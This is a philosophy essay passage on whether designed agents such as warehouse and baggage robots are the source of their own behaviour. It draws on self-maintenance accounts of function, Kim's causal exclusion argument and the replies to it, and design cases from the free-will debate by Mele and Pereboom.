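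These results conflict with McAdam's account because he counts the baggage robot as a self-mover, and also because he credits movements to the whole agent when one part, the controller, has the function of producing them. Barandiaran and his co-authors think that a subsystem regulating everything else by a fixed norm would be an external constraint on the agent. They admit that reflexes are a problem for their view, since a reflex can be useful while working independently of the rest of the animal. Much animal behaviour depends on specialised parts, so McAdam's more relaxed requirement seems better here. One can accept it and still hold that the norm must come from the agent's own organisation.

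### What it is for an organism to cause its own behaviour

Self-maintenance may explain what the bacterium's swimming is for without showing that the bacterium causes it. Desmond (2023) raises this problem in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*. He argues that if natural selection built a mechanism that takes bacteria towards food, much as an engineer builds a robot lawnmower, then the bacterium causes its swimming no more than the lawnmower causes its mowing.

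Desmond writes B for an organism's behaviour and Γ for the combination of stimuli it receives. Suppose that B = f(Γ), so that each combination of stimuli has exactly one response, and that an algorithm could compute f. A list of commands could then connect every stimulus to its response, and natural selection could have produced the list. Desmond calls such behaviour "pre-decided".

Desmond thinks that an organism causes its own behaviour when its inherited goals conflict and it settles the conflict itself. Suppose a gazelle is feeding when it sees a lion. At a certain distance, neither its inherited tendency to eat nor its inherited tendency to flee prevails. The gazelle may shift its head to see better, or move away a little and watch whether the lion follows, before it runs or goes back to eating. Desmond compares this to symmetry breaking in physics. When a magnet cools below a certain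 temperature, the spins in each region line up in one direction, although the laws of physics favour no direction. A rock balanced on a cliff edge also tips one way or the other, but a gust of wind determines which, whereas the gazelle acts to resolve its own hesitation.

A defender of the tracing argument will ask how the gazelle resolves the conflict. If its brain weighs hunger against distance in a way that it inherited, natural selection seems to have settled the matter in advance, only with a longer list. If nothing in the gazelle settles the matter, the result is random, and Desmond agrees that random choice is not agency. He replies that evolution can give an animal the capacity to weigh its goals without doing the weighing for it. This is close to the idea of a second-order function and has the same weakness, since the reply depends on how much the inherited capacity leaves open.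 Desmond offers no general rule for deciding this, and he does not reach a verdict on bacteria, which can pause when their receptors pull them in opposite directions.

Desmond's model also does not require self-maintenance. Suppose the baggage robot has a nearly flat battery and a suitcase for a flight that is about to close, and its engineers never ranked these two concerns. If it slows down, checks the departure board and then heads for the plane, it seems to do roughly what the gazelle does. Desmond intends his broad notion of agency to cover artificial intelligence as well as organisms, so he gives little support to the claim that *only* self-maintaining beings can be the source of what they do.

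### Whether natural selection already explains everything

The biologists James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne deny that any of this talk of agency is useful. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), they argue that natural selection explains why organisms behave as if they had goals, and that ordinary mechanisms explain how. In their view, saying that the organism "determines itself" adds nothing testable.

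They argue that saying an organism pursues the goal of healing does not tell us which signals start the repair of a wound, or why repair sometimes goes wrong. An experimenter also cannot check whether the whole cell, as opposed to its parts, caused some change, because nobody can alter a whole cell without altering some part or property of it. They also argue that a reliable tendency is not enough for a goal, since animals very reliably die but nobody thinks death is their goal. DiFrisco repeated the general complaint to Quanta Magazine (2026), calling agency a psychological concept that risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

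The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of aiming at too broad a target. He agrees that anyone who thinks neither mechanism nor natural selection can explain agency would need very good evidence. But a theory of self-maintenance does not have to claim this. DiFrisco and Gawne treat such theories separately. They accept that the parts of a cell depend on one another to keep the cell going, and object only that biologists can describe this without the word "agency".

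That objection is fair as advice to biologists, but it leaves the philosophical question open. Natural selection explains why there are bacteria that swim towards sugar, but this does not show that swimming serves the individual bacterium, since selection can favour traits that harm the individual, as it does in salmon. The self-maintenance theorist asks what counts as going well or badly for the individual, and can answer without inventing an extra cause. The theory can also explain simply why death is not a goal, since dying does not maintain the thing that dies.

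### Acts that do nothing for survival

But much animal behaviour does not maintain the animal either. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they suffer liver damage and internal bleeding, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males live longer when experimenters keep them away from females. DiFrisco and Gawne use the example to show that we cannot tell what is adaptive by asking what looks good for the individual. It is also a problem for the view that an animal's own functions are the ones that keep it in existence, because mating would then not be one of them.

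Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond to the problem of reproduction by considering an organisation that extends across generations, which the dying male helps to maintain. This may preserve the claim that his reproductive organs have functions, but makes it harder to say that the functions are *his own*. If a lineage can supply the standard, it is unclear why an airport could not supply one for its robot, unless the reason is that the lineage produced the male while the airport only bought the robot.

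Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, makes a more everyday objection. An animal may try to catch an insect that it could easily do without. It has a goal and can fail to reach it, but failing will not kill it. Defenders can partly answer this by allowing for degrees. Saborido and Moreno developed a notion of organisational malfunction to help explain health and disease, and Barandiaran and his co-authors say that a norm can concern a mild imbalance that does not directly threaten the agent. This covers a missed meal well enough, but not a magpie's interest in something that it cannot eat or use.

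Fulda therefore defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach and keep by adjusting what it does to the circumstances. For example, a cheetah counts as trying to catch a gazelle because it would have turned left if the gazelle had. In his view, self-maintenance helps explain how organisms are physically able to have goals, but it does not define what a goal is. He also holds that an organism's goals are intrinsic to it, whereas the goals of a thermostat or guided missile derive from its design.

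The missile would also have turned left if its target had, so flexible pursuit cannot be what makes the cheetah's goals its own. Fulda takes the contrast between intrinsic and designed goals from Daniel Nicholson and does not defend it at length. He could draw the line by whether a system maintains itself, but then he would have to give the self-maintenance account a larger role than he allows it. Drawing the line by whether the system had a designer would assume what the tracing argument is meant to prove.

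Barandiaran and his co-authors have another way to cover acts that do not serve survival. They say that things other than bodies also maintain themselves, possibly including habits and the coherence of a person's behaviour. A hunger striker may be damaging her body to remain the kind of person she has spent years becoming. But bad habits maintain themselves too. Each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next one, and the craving of Frankfurt's addict could supply a norm in the same way as his wish to be free of it. To say which norm is the addict's own, the theory would have to explain which self-maintaining pattern counts as him, which is the question Frankfurt started with.

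### Building a machine that maintains itself

None of the three conditions concerns how an agent came to exist. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own, partly because organisms have to resist decay by making their own components. They say that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it. Their prediction may be reasonable for current kinds of machines, but it would apply less easily to something that made its own components.

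Barandiaran and his co-authors expect people to make self-maintaining agents. They point to research on protocells, simple chemical systems with some of the organisation of living cells, and say that agency does not require life. Suppose a chemist assembles a protocell that rebuilds its membrane and moves towards the chemicals it needs. It meets their conditions for agency, even though the chemist chose every ingredient. A supporter of the view can hardly deny this because of the chemist's role, since the view holds that the norm comes from the system's present organisation. So the self-maintenance account, if it is right, gives a reason to reject the premise that an agent's behaviour has its source in whoever chose the things that determine it. It does not show that designed agents cannot have functions of their own.

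The same reasoning has an odd result for robots. Imagine a baggage robot that can replace all its worn parts, at an airport that gives it electricity and materials only in return for delivered suitcases. Carrying suitcases helps keep the robot in existence, so by the definition at the start of this section, it is the robot's own function. The airport could have made any other job the robot's own function in the same way.

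That seems too easy. A prisoner who has to break stones for his food stays alive by doing so, but we would not usually call breaking stones his own purpose. The defender should say that staying alive is the prisoner's own end, and that his captors have made their work a means to it. Similarly, the robot's own function would be to keep itself going, while carrying suitcases would still be the airport's purpose for it. Dennett's giant robot, with its owner asleep inside, could be in much the same position. When it repairs its leg, it might be serving both itself and the sleeper, and the difference would show only if it had to sacrifice one for the other.

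### Evolving agents instead of designing them

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) proposes another way to produce artificial agents that act on their own account. Gudmunsen holds that moral agents must be both autonomous and able to respond to moral reasons, and argues that artificial systems normally fail to combine the two. A system that follows people's moral guidance relies on their judgement, and designed systems generally lack autonomy, although some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve, using work in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems.

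An experimenter still has to start the process by deciding what the first organisms are like, what resources they compete for and how copying introduces changes. If these choices amount to designing whatever evolves, the proposal only places the designer a few generations earlier.

Selection is sometimes clearly a form of design. Suppose an engineer generates ten thousand robot controllers, keeps those that move the most baggage, varies them and repeats the test. She may have no idea how the winning controller works, but she has selected it for doing the job she set, much as shepherds selected collies for gathering sheep. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system optimised for an externally fixed function should not count as a model of agency, and this controller is such a system.

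Now suppose she gives no scores. She sets up a simulated world in which programs need energy to run and copy themselves, and then leaves it alone. Programs that find energy multiply, and the rest disappear. She has chosen the conditions for survival, but not what survives or how. One lineage might hunt, and another might live on what the hunters leave. She did not design the hunting, any more than someone who digs a pond designs the habits of the frogs that later breed there.

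Most real experiments would fall between these cases, and the designer's aims matter as well as her methods. If she knew from earlier trials that a certain shortage of energy always produced hunters, and created the shortage to get hunters, she would have designed the hunting through the environment, which is something like what Turing called cheating by a machine's teacher. Even then, a program that hunts to keep itself running would have a stake in succeeding that the baggage controller lacks, so the self-maintenance theorist could still count the hunting as the program's own.

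Moral agents are a harder case than hunters, because people who want to create moral agents care which values those agents end up with. An experimenter could reward cooperation heavily enough to make cooperative agents almost certain to evolve, but she would then be selecting for a trait she had picked. If she leaves the outcome open, the agents have a better claim to their values, but she has less reason to expect those values to be moral. Gudmunsen allows that evolution may produce agents that respond to only some moral reasons.

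## Can an abstract function cause what its implementation already causes?

A program that evolved to hunt in a simulated world may have a function of its own, but the computer's circuits carry out every step of the hunt. The warehouse robot's arm lifts a box because current flows through its motors. If the circuits are enough to produce the movement, it is hard to see what the function adds. If it adds nothing, having a function can hardly make an agent the source of its actions, wherever that function came from.

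McAdam can avoid the problem, because he claims only that a movement *counts* as the agent's when the right part produces it. Anyone who claims that the overall function helps cause the movement has to answer two objections. One applies to anything that depends on smaller-scale physical causes, and the other is that functions in particular are the wrong sort of thing to cause movement.

### Kim's exclusion argument

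Jaegwon Kim aimed his argument at nonreductive physicalism. On this view, a person's mental states depend entirely on her physical states but are not identical with them, because very different physical states could realise the same mental state. The robot's goal of clearing the aisles depends on its circuits in much the same way, so we can restate the argument for the robot:

1. Whenever the robot moves, some physical state of its circuits suffices for the movement.
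2. The robot's goal is not identical with that physical state, since a robot with different circuits could have the same goal.
3. An event cannot have two distinct sufficient causes, except in special cases such as two marksmen hitting the same victim at once.
4. The robot's movement is not a special case of this kind.
5. So the robot's goal does not cause its movement.

The third step is the causal exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the resulting problem the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism.

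*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim accepted that there are mental causes and gave up nonreductive physicalism. One could likewise say that the robot's goal is identical to the state of its circuits, and so causes whatever they cause. But then two robots with different circuits would not have the same goal, and we would have to give up the idea that one overall function can have many implementations.

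The argument may also prove too much. The circuits are made of atoms, and many arrangements of atoms would make circuits that work equally well. If the goal causes nothing because the circuits already cause the action, then the circuits also seem to cause nothing, because the atoms already cause it. Ned Block later pressed this objection against Kim, asking whether causal powers would drain away to ever lower levels.

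### Why functions look like the wrong kind of cause

Block had already raised a different problem in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990). Many philosophers think that being in pain is being in some state with certain typical causes, such as an injury, and certain typical effects, such as a cry. Block doubted that a property defined in this way could cause the effects that define it. A sleeping pill, for example, is dormitive, which means that it contains some chemical that makes people sleep. The chemical puts the patient to sleep, and the pill's dormitivity doesn't seem to cause the sleep as well. If the robot's function is to be in some state that gets the aisles cleared, that function seems unable to get them cleared for the same reason.

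Block allowed an exception when somebody recognises the property. A patient might doze off because she has read "sleeping pill" on the bottle. A manager might rent a robot because it is for clearing aisles, so its function can affect what people do with it. But this doesn't help explain how the function could move the robot's own arm.

If a function depends on history, it is unclear how it can help cause a present action, because that history is over. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) discusses a comparison Dretske used to state a similar worry about the meaning of mental states. A brick that breaks a window may have come from Hoboken, but its origin has nothing to do with why the window broke. Likewise, a shopkeeper accepts a genuine banknote because of how it looks, and would have accepted a good forgery too. A robot that matched the warehouse robot atom for atom, but had come together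 by chance, would also have lifted the box. That engineers built the real robot for this purpose therefore seems irrelevant to why it lifted the box tonight.

Block's problem applies most directly to causal-role accounts of function, while the problem about history applies to accounts based on selection or a maker's intentions. The problem about history doesn't apply to the self-maintenance account, but Block's still does.

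### Program explanation and proportional causes

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed in 1990 that a property can explain an effect without producing it. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass flask and the glass cracks. One molecule produces the crack by hitting the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature doesn't produce the crack, but it makes it almost certain that some molecule will. If this molecule had missed, another would have cracked the flask. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the cracking, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that electrical events in the machine will produce the right result without itself moving any electrons.

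On this view, the robot's goal programs for the lifting of the box, meaning that it ensures that some series of signals will lift it. Citing the goal tells us that the robot would have used other signals if the box had fallen elsewhere, which a record of the actual signals leaves out. This is enough for someone who only wants functions to explain behaviour, but anyone who accepts it grants Kim's claim that the circuits alone produce the lifting.

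Stephen Yablo made a bolder reply in 1992. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things, and that pecks when it is shown a crimson target. Crimson is a shade of red, and the target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, so the exclusion principle implies that its being red did not cause the peck. Yablo thought that its being red was the cause. The pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too, so "because it was crimson" gives more detail than the explanation needs. In his terminology, a cause should be *proportional* to its effect.

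### A test for making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned proportionality into an exact test. On their account, F makes a difference to G when both of these conditions hold:

- (i) G is present in every relevantly similar possible situation in which F is present.
- (ii) G is absent in every relevantly similar possible situation in which F is absent.

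Suppose a drug cures patients who take 150 milligrams or more but not those who take less. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. "A dose above 50 milligrams" did not make the difference. It fails condition (i), because 100 milligrams would not have cured her. "A dose of exactly 150 milligrams" fails condition (ii), because 200 milligrams would also have cured her. "A dose of at least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions.

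List and Menzies apply the test to work by Richard Andersen and his colleagues, who recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes where the animal means to reach. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence, the monkey would still have had the same intention and reached for the same piece of fruit. List and Menzies conclude that the intention passes the test, while the exact firing pattern fails condition (ii). The recordings alone do not establish this, since the program was wrong about a third of the time and, for simplicity, List and Menzies consider only causes that guarantee their effects.

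Suppose the warehouse robot runs one of four programs each night, according to a rota. Three of them clear fallen boxes off the floor but share no code. One is a planner with a map, another is a set of rules that respond to the sensors, and the third is a neural network trained on recordings of human workers. The fourth program makes the robot patrol for intruders and drive round any boxes. The robot has the goal of clearing the aisles when it is in a state that steers it towards clear aisles, no matter where the boxes have fallen. Any of the three box-clearing programs puts it in such a state.

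Tonight the robot runs the planner, goes round by the loading dock and puts a fallen box back on its shelf at 2.14. Suppose we vary only the program and keep the box, the battery and the warehouse layout the same. If the rota had not selected the planner, it would have selected one of the other box-clearing programs. The robot would have lacked the goal only if it had been on patrol.

| Program | Has the goal? | Box back on its shelf? | By the loading dock, at 2.14? |
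|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (actual) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patrol | No | No | No |

The goal, rather than the planner, made the difference to whether the box got back on its shelf. The goal passes condition (i) because all three programs that give the robot this goal get the box there, and it passes condition (ii) because the patrolling robot leaves the box on the floor. The planner also passes condition (i), but it fails condition (ii) because the rules or the network would have put the box back without it.

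The results change if we describe the act more specifically, as putting the box back by way of the loading dock at 2.14. The goal now fails condition (i), because with the rules or the network, the robot would have had the same goal but taken another route or arrived at another time. The planner meets both conditions because only it produces that route and time. So the goal explains why the robot put the box back but not its route or timing, which the planner explains.

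List and Menzies call a causal relation *realisation-insensitive* when the effect would still occur if the cause were realised slightly differently, as with the goal and the shelved box. Other relations are sensitive to such changes. Suppose the battery is so low that only the planner's economical route would get the box to its shelf. If the rota could easily have selected another program, the goal fails condition (i), and only the planner made the difference. If the rota would have selected another program only after some unusual change, List and Menzies exclude situations with another program when they test the goal, but have to consider them when they test the planner, so both pass. They conclude that whether a cause at one level excludes a cause at another depends on the system, so we cannot settle this just by thinking about what causation is.

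### Whether the test is a good one

Kim would reject this test because he held that causing something means producing it, which is a stronger relation than making a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what producing is. If it meant only reliably guaranteeing an effect, a man who took contraceptive pills would produce his own failure to get pregnant. Kim could instead have meant something like passing on energy. But the energy that lifts the box comes from the robot's battery, and hardly any comes from the controller. On that reading, there would be little reason to say that the controller moves the robot, even though Kim's argument was supposed to favour controllers as causes.

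In realisation-insensitive cases, List and Menzies also conclude that the implementation is *not* a cause of the effect. This claim, which they call downwards exclusion, is harder to believe. The planner sent the signals that moved the arm, so it would be strange to deny that it helped to get the box back on its shelf. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* argues that evidence that every caused event has a sufficient physical condition also seems to be evidence that every such event has a physical cause. The contraceptive pills example shows that something can guarantee an effect without causing it, but the planner, unlike the pills, was part of the process that led to the effect. It seems better to use the test to show that the goal is a cause, but not to show that the planner isn't one. On this reading, the planner fails the test only because the robot could have put the box back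 without that particular program.

The result also depends on which situations we count as relevantly similar. If the robot had no other box-clearing programs, then without the planner it might have stood still all night. The planner would then have passed condition (ii) for the shelved box. List and Menzies admit that they usually assume a close substitute for the actual realiser. Their defence is that people expect a cause to still have its effect if circumstances change slightly. They use an example from David Lewis, in which a letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job. Another candidate therefore takes a job in a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived or died, but we are reluctant to say that the letter caused their deaths, because many small changes would have broken the connection.

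Lalor gives an example in which the connection is unusually robust. A man in Missouri sets out to see the Pacific. He uses maps, road signs and the feel of the steering wheel, and turns back when he takes the wrong exit. Many journeys would have got him there, and his intention stays the same throughout. Lalor concludes that the intention explains his arrival better than the details of his brain do. He also argues that what an intention can cause depends partly on the world outside the head, because a man with an identical brain on a planet with different roads would drive a different route. This second argument is less convincing, since the different roads could explain the different routes even if the two men's intentions had the same powers, just as the same key may open one door and not another.

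Block's objection is a more serious problem for the test. Dormitive pills make people sleep and other pills do not, so being dormitive meets both conditions. But it may meet them because of how "dormitive" is defined, rather than because being dormitive causes sleep. To avoid this problem, we have to identify the robot's goal by something other than the effect we want it to explain. We can identify it by how the robot would steer in many different situations, including some in which it would never reach the box. The robot can then have the goal and fail because its battery is flat, so it is not true by definition that a robot with this goal puts tonight's box back on its shelf.

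DiFrisco and Gawne raised a related worry about organisms, saying that nobody can alter a whole cell without altering some part of it. Similarly, nobody can change the robot's goal without changing its program. But we can compare program changes that preserve the goal with those that remove it, and only those that remove it leave the box on the floor.

### From a goal to a proper function

The test concerns the robot's goal, a state it is in tonight. Its proper function is different, because the robot keeps its function even when its controller has failed and it cannot move. So having the function does not guarantee that the box gets back on its shelf, and the function fails condition (i) unless we compare only robots in working order. Even then, if the function depends on the robot's history, the chance duplicate lacks it but still puts the box back, so the function also has difficulty meeting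 condition (ii).

Koons's *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* offers a different way for a function to be a cause. It builds on an idea shared by Wright and Charles Taylor that something occurs for the sake of a result when it occurs *because* it tends to bring that result about. For example, birds have wings partly because wings enable flight. Koons calls this higher-order causation because the causal connection between wings and flight itself helps to cause the wings.

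Millikan objected that only past wings can explain the wings that birds have now, since the fact that wings *now* enable flight cannot bring anything about in the present. Koons answers that the tendency of wings to enable flight is a timeless fact, and that such facts can be parts of causes. He makes this precise with a theory of *situations*, versions of the world that include only some of its facts. If a situation that includes the events that led to today's birds, but leaves out the connection between wings and flight, is not enough to bring about today's wings, the connection was an indispensable part of their cause.

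This is a good account of why birds have wings, but part of Millikan's objection still holds. The timeless connection helped cause today's wings only through particular birds that flew and bred. Koons himself says that selection explains functions indirectly and retrospectively, and that a designer's intentions play the same mediating role for things people make. The engineers fitted the robot with a controller because controllers can steer. Higher-order causation therefore explains why the robot has a controller, much as Dretske's structuring causes do, but not why the arm rose at 2.14.

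Koons also tries to explain functions without relying on a thing's actual history. He imagines a bird that forms by chance in a swamp and flies. He says that its wings have the function of enabling flight because anything organised like this is far more likely to have come from natural selection than from chance. A stone naturally shaped like a crude arrowhead has no such function, since stones like that often form by accident. Koons's account also gives the chance robot a function, because robots hardly ever assemble themselves. But a fact about how such things usually arise doesn't cause this bird to fly or this robot to lift a box, so the account doesn't make the function any more of a cause.

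Koons's reply to Kim is more useful here. He argues that a movement can have two total causes. One consists of functional states and a law that connects them with the movement, and the other consists of physical states and a physical law. This would be objectionable only if the two causes were independent, as when two marksmen happen to shoot the same man and either could have fired without the other. The robot's two causes are not independent, because it cannot run the planner without having the goal of clearing the aisles. Koons grants that the physical explanation is in some sense more fundamental, but he denies that it competes with the functional one.

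Koons's reply and the List and Menzies test together make a good case that the robot's goal is among the causes of what it does, but they don't show that its proper function is. However, McAdam's account requires the function mainly as a standard that the robot can fall short of, which is consistent with the goal and the circuits alone moving the arm.

### Which function is the overall one?

Even as a standard, the overall function may be less definite than McAdam assumes. The robot's function could be lifting boxes, clearing the aisles, keeping the warehouse safe or saving its owners money. The same actions usually serve all of these purposes, but suppose a worker puts a box in the aisle to keep people away from a wet floor. If the robot moves the box, it does well at clearing the aisle but badly at keeping the warehouse safe. McAdam's argument starts from the claim that the agent has *a*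 proper function, but the robot seems to have several.

Winning treats such cases as a version of the *generality problem*, which philosophers first raised about knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a belief has good support if a reliable process produced it. But when Mary recognises a friend across the street, the process she uses could be classified as eyesight, eyesight in poor light, or eyesight on a Tuesday. These types may differ in reliability, and the theory does not specify which one to assess. Theories of function face the same difficulty, as with the newborn's heart.

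We can use the List and Menzies test to choose between descriptions of a goal once we have picked an effect. "Doing something useful" is too broad to explain why the box got back on its shelf, because a robot with that goal might have swept the floor instead. "Clearing the aisles by way of the loading dock" is too narrow. But if we pick a different effect, such as the exact route, the best description changes, so the test does not identify any one of them as the overall function.

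In a 1995 paper, Karen Neander answered that we should look for the lowest level of description that suits the part. Suppose a mutation in antelopes changes their haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen, which lets them live on higher ground, which helps them survive. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, but it produces the later ones only *by* taking up oxygen. If a predator keeps the herd off the high ground, nothing is wrong with the haemoglobin. Neander concluded that we should judge a part first by its most immediate contribution, the last one we reach in explaining the larger system before we start breaking the part itself into components.

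On Neander's view, the robot's controller should turn sensor readings into suitable motor signals, and the robot as a whole should get fallen boxes off the floor. A robot that does this has not malfunctioned even if the warehouse goes bankrupt. McAdam can still say that the controller serves the robot's wider function, because Neander does not deny that parts have further functions. Neander's answer is less decisive when two descriptions are almost equally immediate. Suppose a careless worker knocks boxes down as quickly as the robot picks them up. The robot lifts every box, but the aisle is never clear, and it is not obvious whether lifting or clearing is its most immediate contribution.

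Winning argues that a theory can solve the generality problem only if it includes perspectives, and that the perspective has to be the system's own, a view he calls *internal perspectivalism*. A fairly simple mechanism can have a perspective without having a mind, if it monitors performance, ignores most of the detail and classifies some results as failures. He finds such mechanisms inside cells, which check newly copied DNA, for instance, and cut out mismatched letters. The robot might have a camera that inspects the aisle after each lift and sends the robot back if anything is still in the way. It would then have failed, by its own standard, when the aisle was not clear. If it checked only that the box had left its gripper, its standard would be less demanding.

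This answer suits agents that correct their own mistakes, and it gives us a standard that doesn't depend on an outside observer's interests. But the monitor can go wrong. If dust on the camera makes every aisle look clear, we want to say that the monitor is failing to do what it should, and that requires a further standard. Adding another monitor would only postpone the problem. If we appeal to what the engineers built the camera for, the standard is no longer internal to the robot.

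McAdam may not need a single correct description. He could say that the robot has a series of functions, each of which it performs by performing a narrower one. A movement would then be the robot's own if the part responsible for it serves any function in the series that belongs to the whole robot and not merely to one of its parts. Lifting the box from the wet floor would therefore be the robot's own movement, even if there were no definite answer about whether the robot should have lifted it.

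### Levels of causation and the designer

If the robot's goal caused nothing, the robot would have a poor claim to be the source of its movements, even if nobody had designed it. The arguments about levels address this problem by showing how the goal can be a cause alongside the circuits. The circuits are a *lower-level* cause, because the robot's having the goal tonight consists in their running the planner. But the engineers are an *earlier* cause. Their decisions brought the goal about, but the goal does not consist in those decisions, just as Mary's wish for fresh air does not consist in her parents' having met.

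So none of the objections that Yablo, Koons, and List and Menzies raise against Kim refutes the tracing argument. Its defender can agree that the robot's goal helped to put the box back on its shelf, and still ask why the engineers, who chose both the goal and the program that carries it out, are not the real source of what the robot did. But she cannot use Kim's principle to support her conclusion, because, as List and Menzies note, the principle has to allow for successive causes in a chain.

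## Does a designer in the past displace the agent as the source?

An earlier cause doesn't usually stop later ones from being causes too. The engineers' decisions gave the warehouse robot its goal, and the goal still helped to get the box back on its shelf. The tracing argument succeeds only if the lifting comes from the engineers and not from the robot, and that doesn't follow from the engineers' decisions coming first.

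Philosophers have examined this possibility through *design cases*, thought experiments in which someone creates an agent so that it will later act in a certain way. Most come from the debate about free will and concern moral responsibility, which is roughly deserving praise or blame. An agent can be the source of an action without being morally responsible for it, like the bear that kills a postman but deserves no blame. So even if an argument shows that a designed agent is not responsible for what it does, the agent may still be the source of it.

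### Diana's zygote and Professor Plum

Alfred Mele's case concerns Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. Because she knows the laws and the present state of the universe, she can work out that a zygote with a certain exact constitution, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into someone who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote atom by atom. Thirty years later Mary's son Ernie, a rational and self-controlled adult, thinks the matter over and does what Diana wanted, such as stealing a wallet. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, sets out Mele's argument in three steps:

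1. Ernie is not morally responsible for the event, because Diana designed him to bring it about.
2. In a deterministic universe, no difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any other zygote does matters to responsibility.
3. So in a deterministic universe nobody is morally responsible for anything.

Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion with four stories about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for his own advantage. In each story, Plum often reasons selfishly, but he has no irresistible desires and would have chosen differently in some other situations.

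- In Case 1, neuroscientists influence his reasoning by radio from birth. In Usher's version, they slightly but consistently increase the weight he gives to selfish reasons.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists create him and program him to weigh reasons selfishly, but they cannot control him directly.
- In Case 3, his home and community train him rigorously to reason in this way.
- In Case 4, he grows up normally in a deterministic universe and turns out selfish.

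Pereboom asks anyone who thinks Plum is responsible in Case 4 but not in Case 1 to say where in the series responsibility appears, and why it appears there.

Both arguments attack compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick describe two compatibilist replies, which Michael McKenna named. The *hard line* is that the manipulated agent is responsible after all. The *soft line* is that manipulation differs from determinism in some way that matters, so that Ernie is not responsible but an ordinary thief is. McKenna doubts that the soft line can work for long, because someone can usually rewrite the story to give Ernie whatever the ordinary thief has and Ernie lacks.

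The warehouse engineers are most like the neuroscientists in Case 2, who do their work at the start. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer holds Plum responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, where the manipulation is direct and immediate. Fischer's reason is that the mechanism behind Plum's choices in Case 1 is not Plum's own. (Usher quotes an earlier passage in which Fischer seems to hold Plum responsible in Case 1 too.) The contrast resembles the one between Wolf's operator, who works out each of the android's responses, and a programmer who walks away. If Fischer is right, an agent with a designer in its past can be fully responsible. Being the source of its movements seems to require less than being fully responsible, so it would be surprising if the designer prevented that.

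### Values that an agent cannot shed

People who argue that robots cannot be responsible usually name some capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness. Roboticists tend to reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), therefore assume for the sake of argument that robots have every capacity critics say they lack. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent came to have its capacities and values.

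This idea comes from Mele, who compares two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is just as talented, but has decided after years of reflection that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly remove Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way.

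Beth had values for the brainwashers to remove, whereas a new robot has none. Mele covers this case too, by imagining a devil who creates an agent with its values already in place. He calls a value *compelled* if the agent cannot shed it and did not itself bring about that inability. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's basic goals are compelled in this sense. Even a robot that learns must have some goal to learn by, such as maximising a reward function, which scores what happens. The engineers supply this goal, and the robot seems unable to shed it. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a man who becomes a mercenary under his tyrannical father's influence, goes through a crisis after years of killing, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

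By Mele's definition, though, people also have compelled values, such as their dislike of pain. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing shape people, but reply that the kind of influence matters. Yet if a person can be responsible for going to the dentist even when her reason is an aversion she cannot get rid of, one goal that a robot cannot get rid of should not rule out its responsibility for everything it does. How much the goal leaves the robot to decide must also matter.

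The argument also gives little support to the view that the engineers are the *source*. Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion need not come from an agent. If lightning had burned the same goals into the same circuits, the goals would be just as compelled, but no other agent would be the source of the robot's behaviour. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they extend the argument to deny robots even partial responsibility. They add that people who leave decisions to learning machines, including the programmers, lose control of those decisions and cannot know what they will be. So a robot's history might keep it from being responsible without making anyone else the source of its actions.

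Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, comes closer to the tracing argument by comparing design with covert manipulation. He distinguishes limiting someone's options from shaping her ability to choose. Suppose a man secretly arranges things so that whatever a woman does will hurt her neighbour. She might still be responsible for emptying the neighbour's bank account, since she may have wanted to do that. If the man instead alters her beliefs and desires so that she cannot conceive of sparing the neighbour, Courtenage thinks she is not responsible. Robert Kane calls this second kind of influence covert nonconstraining control, because the victims do what they want without knowing that someone else has determined their desires.

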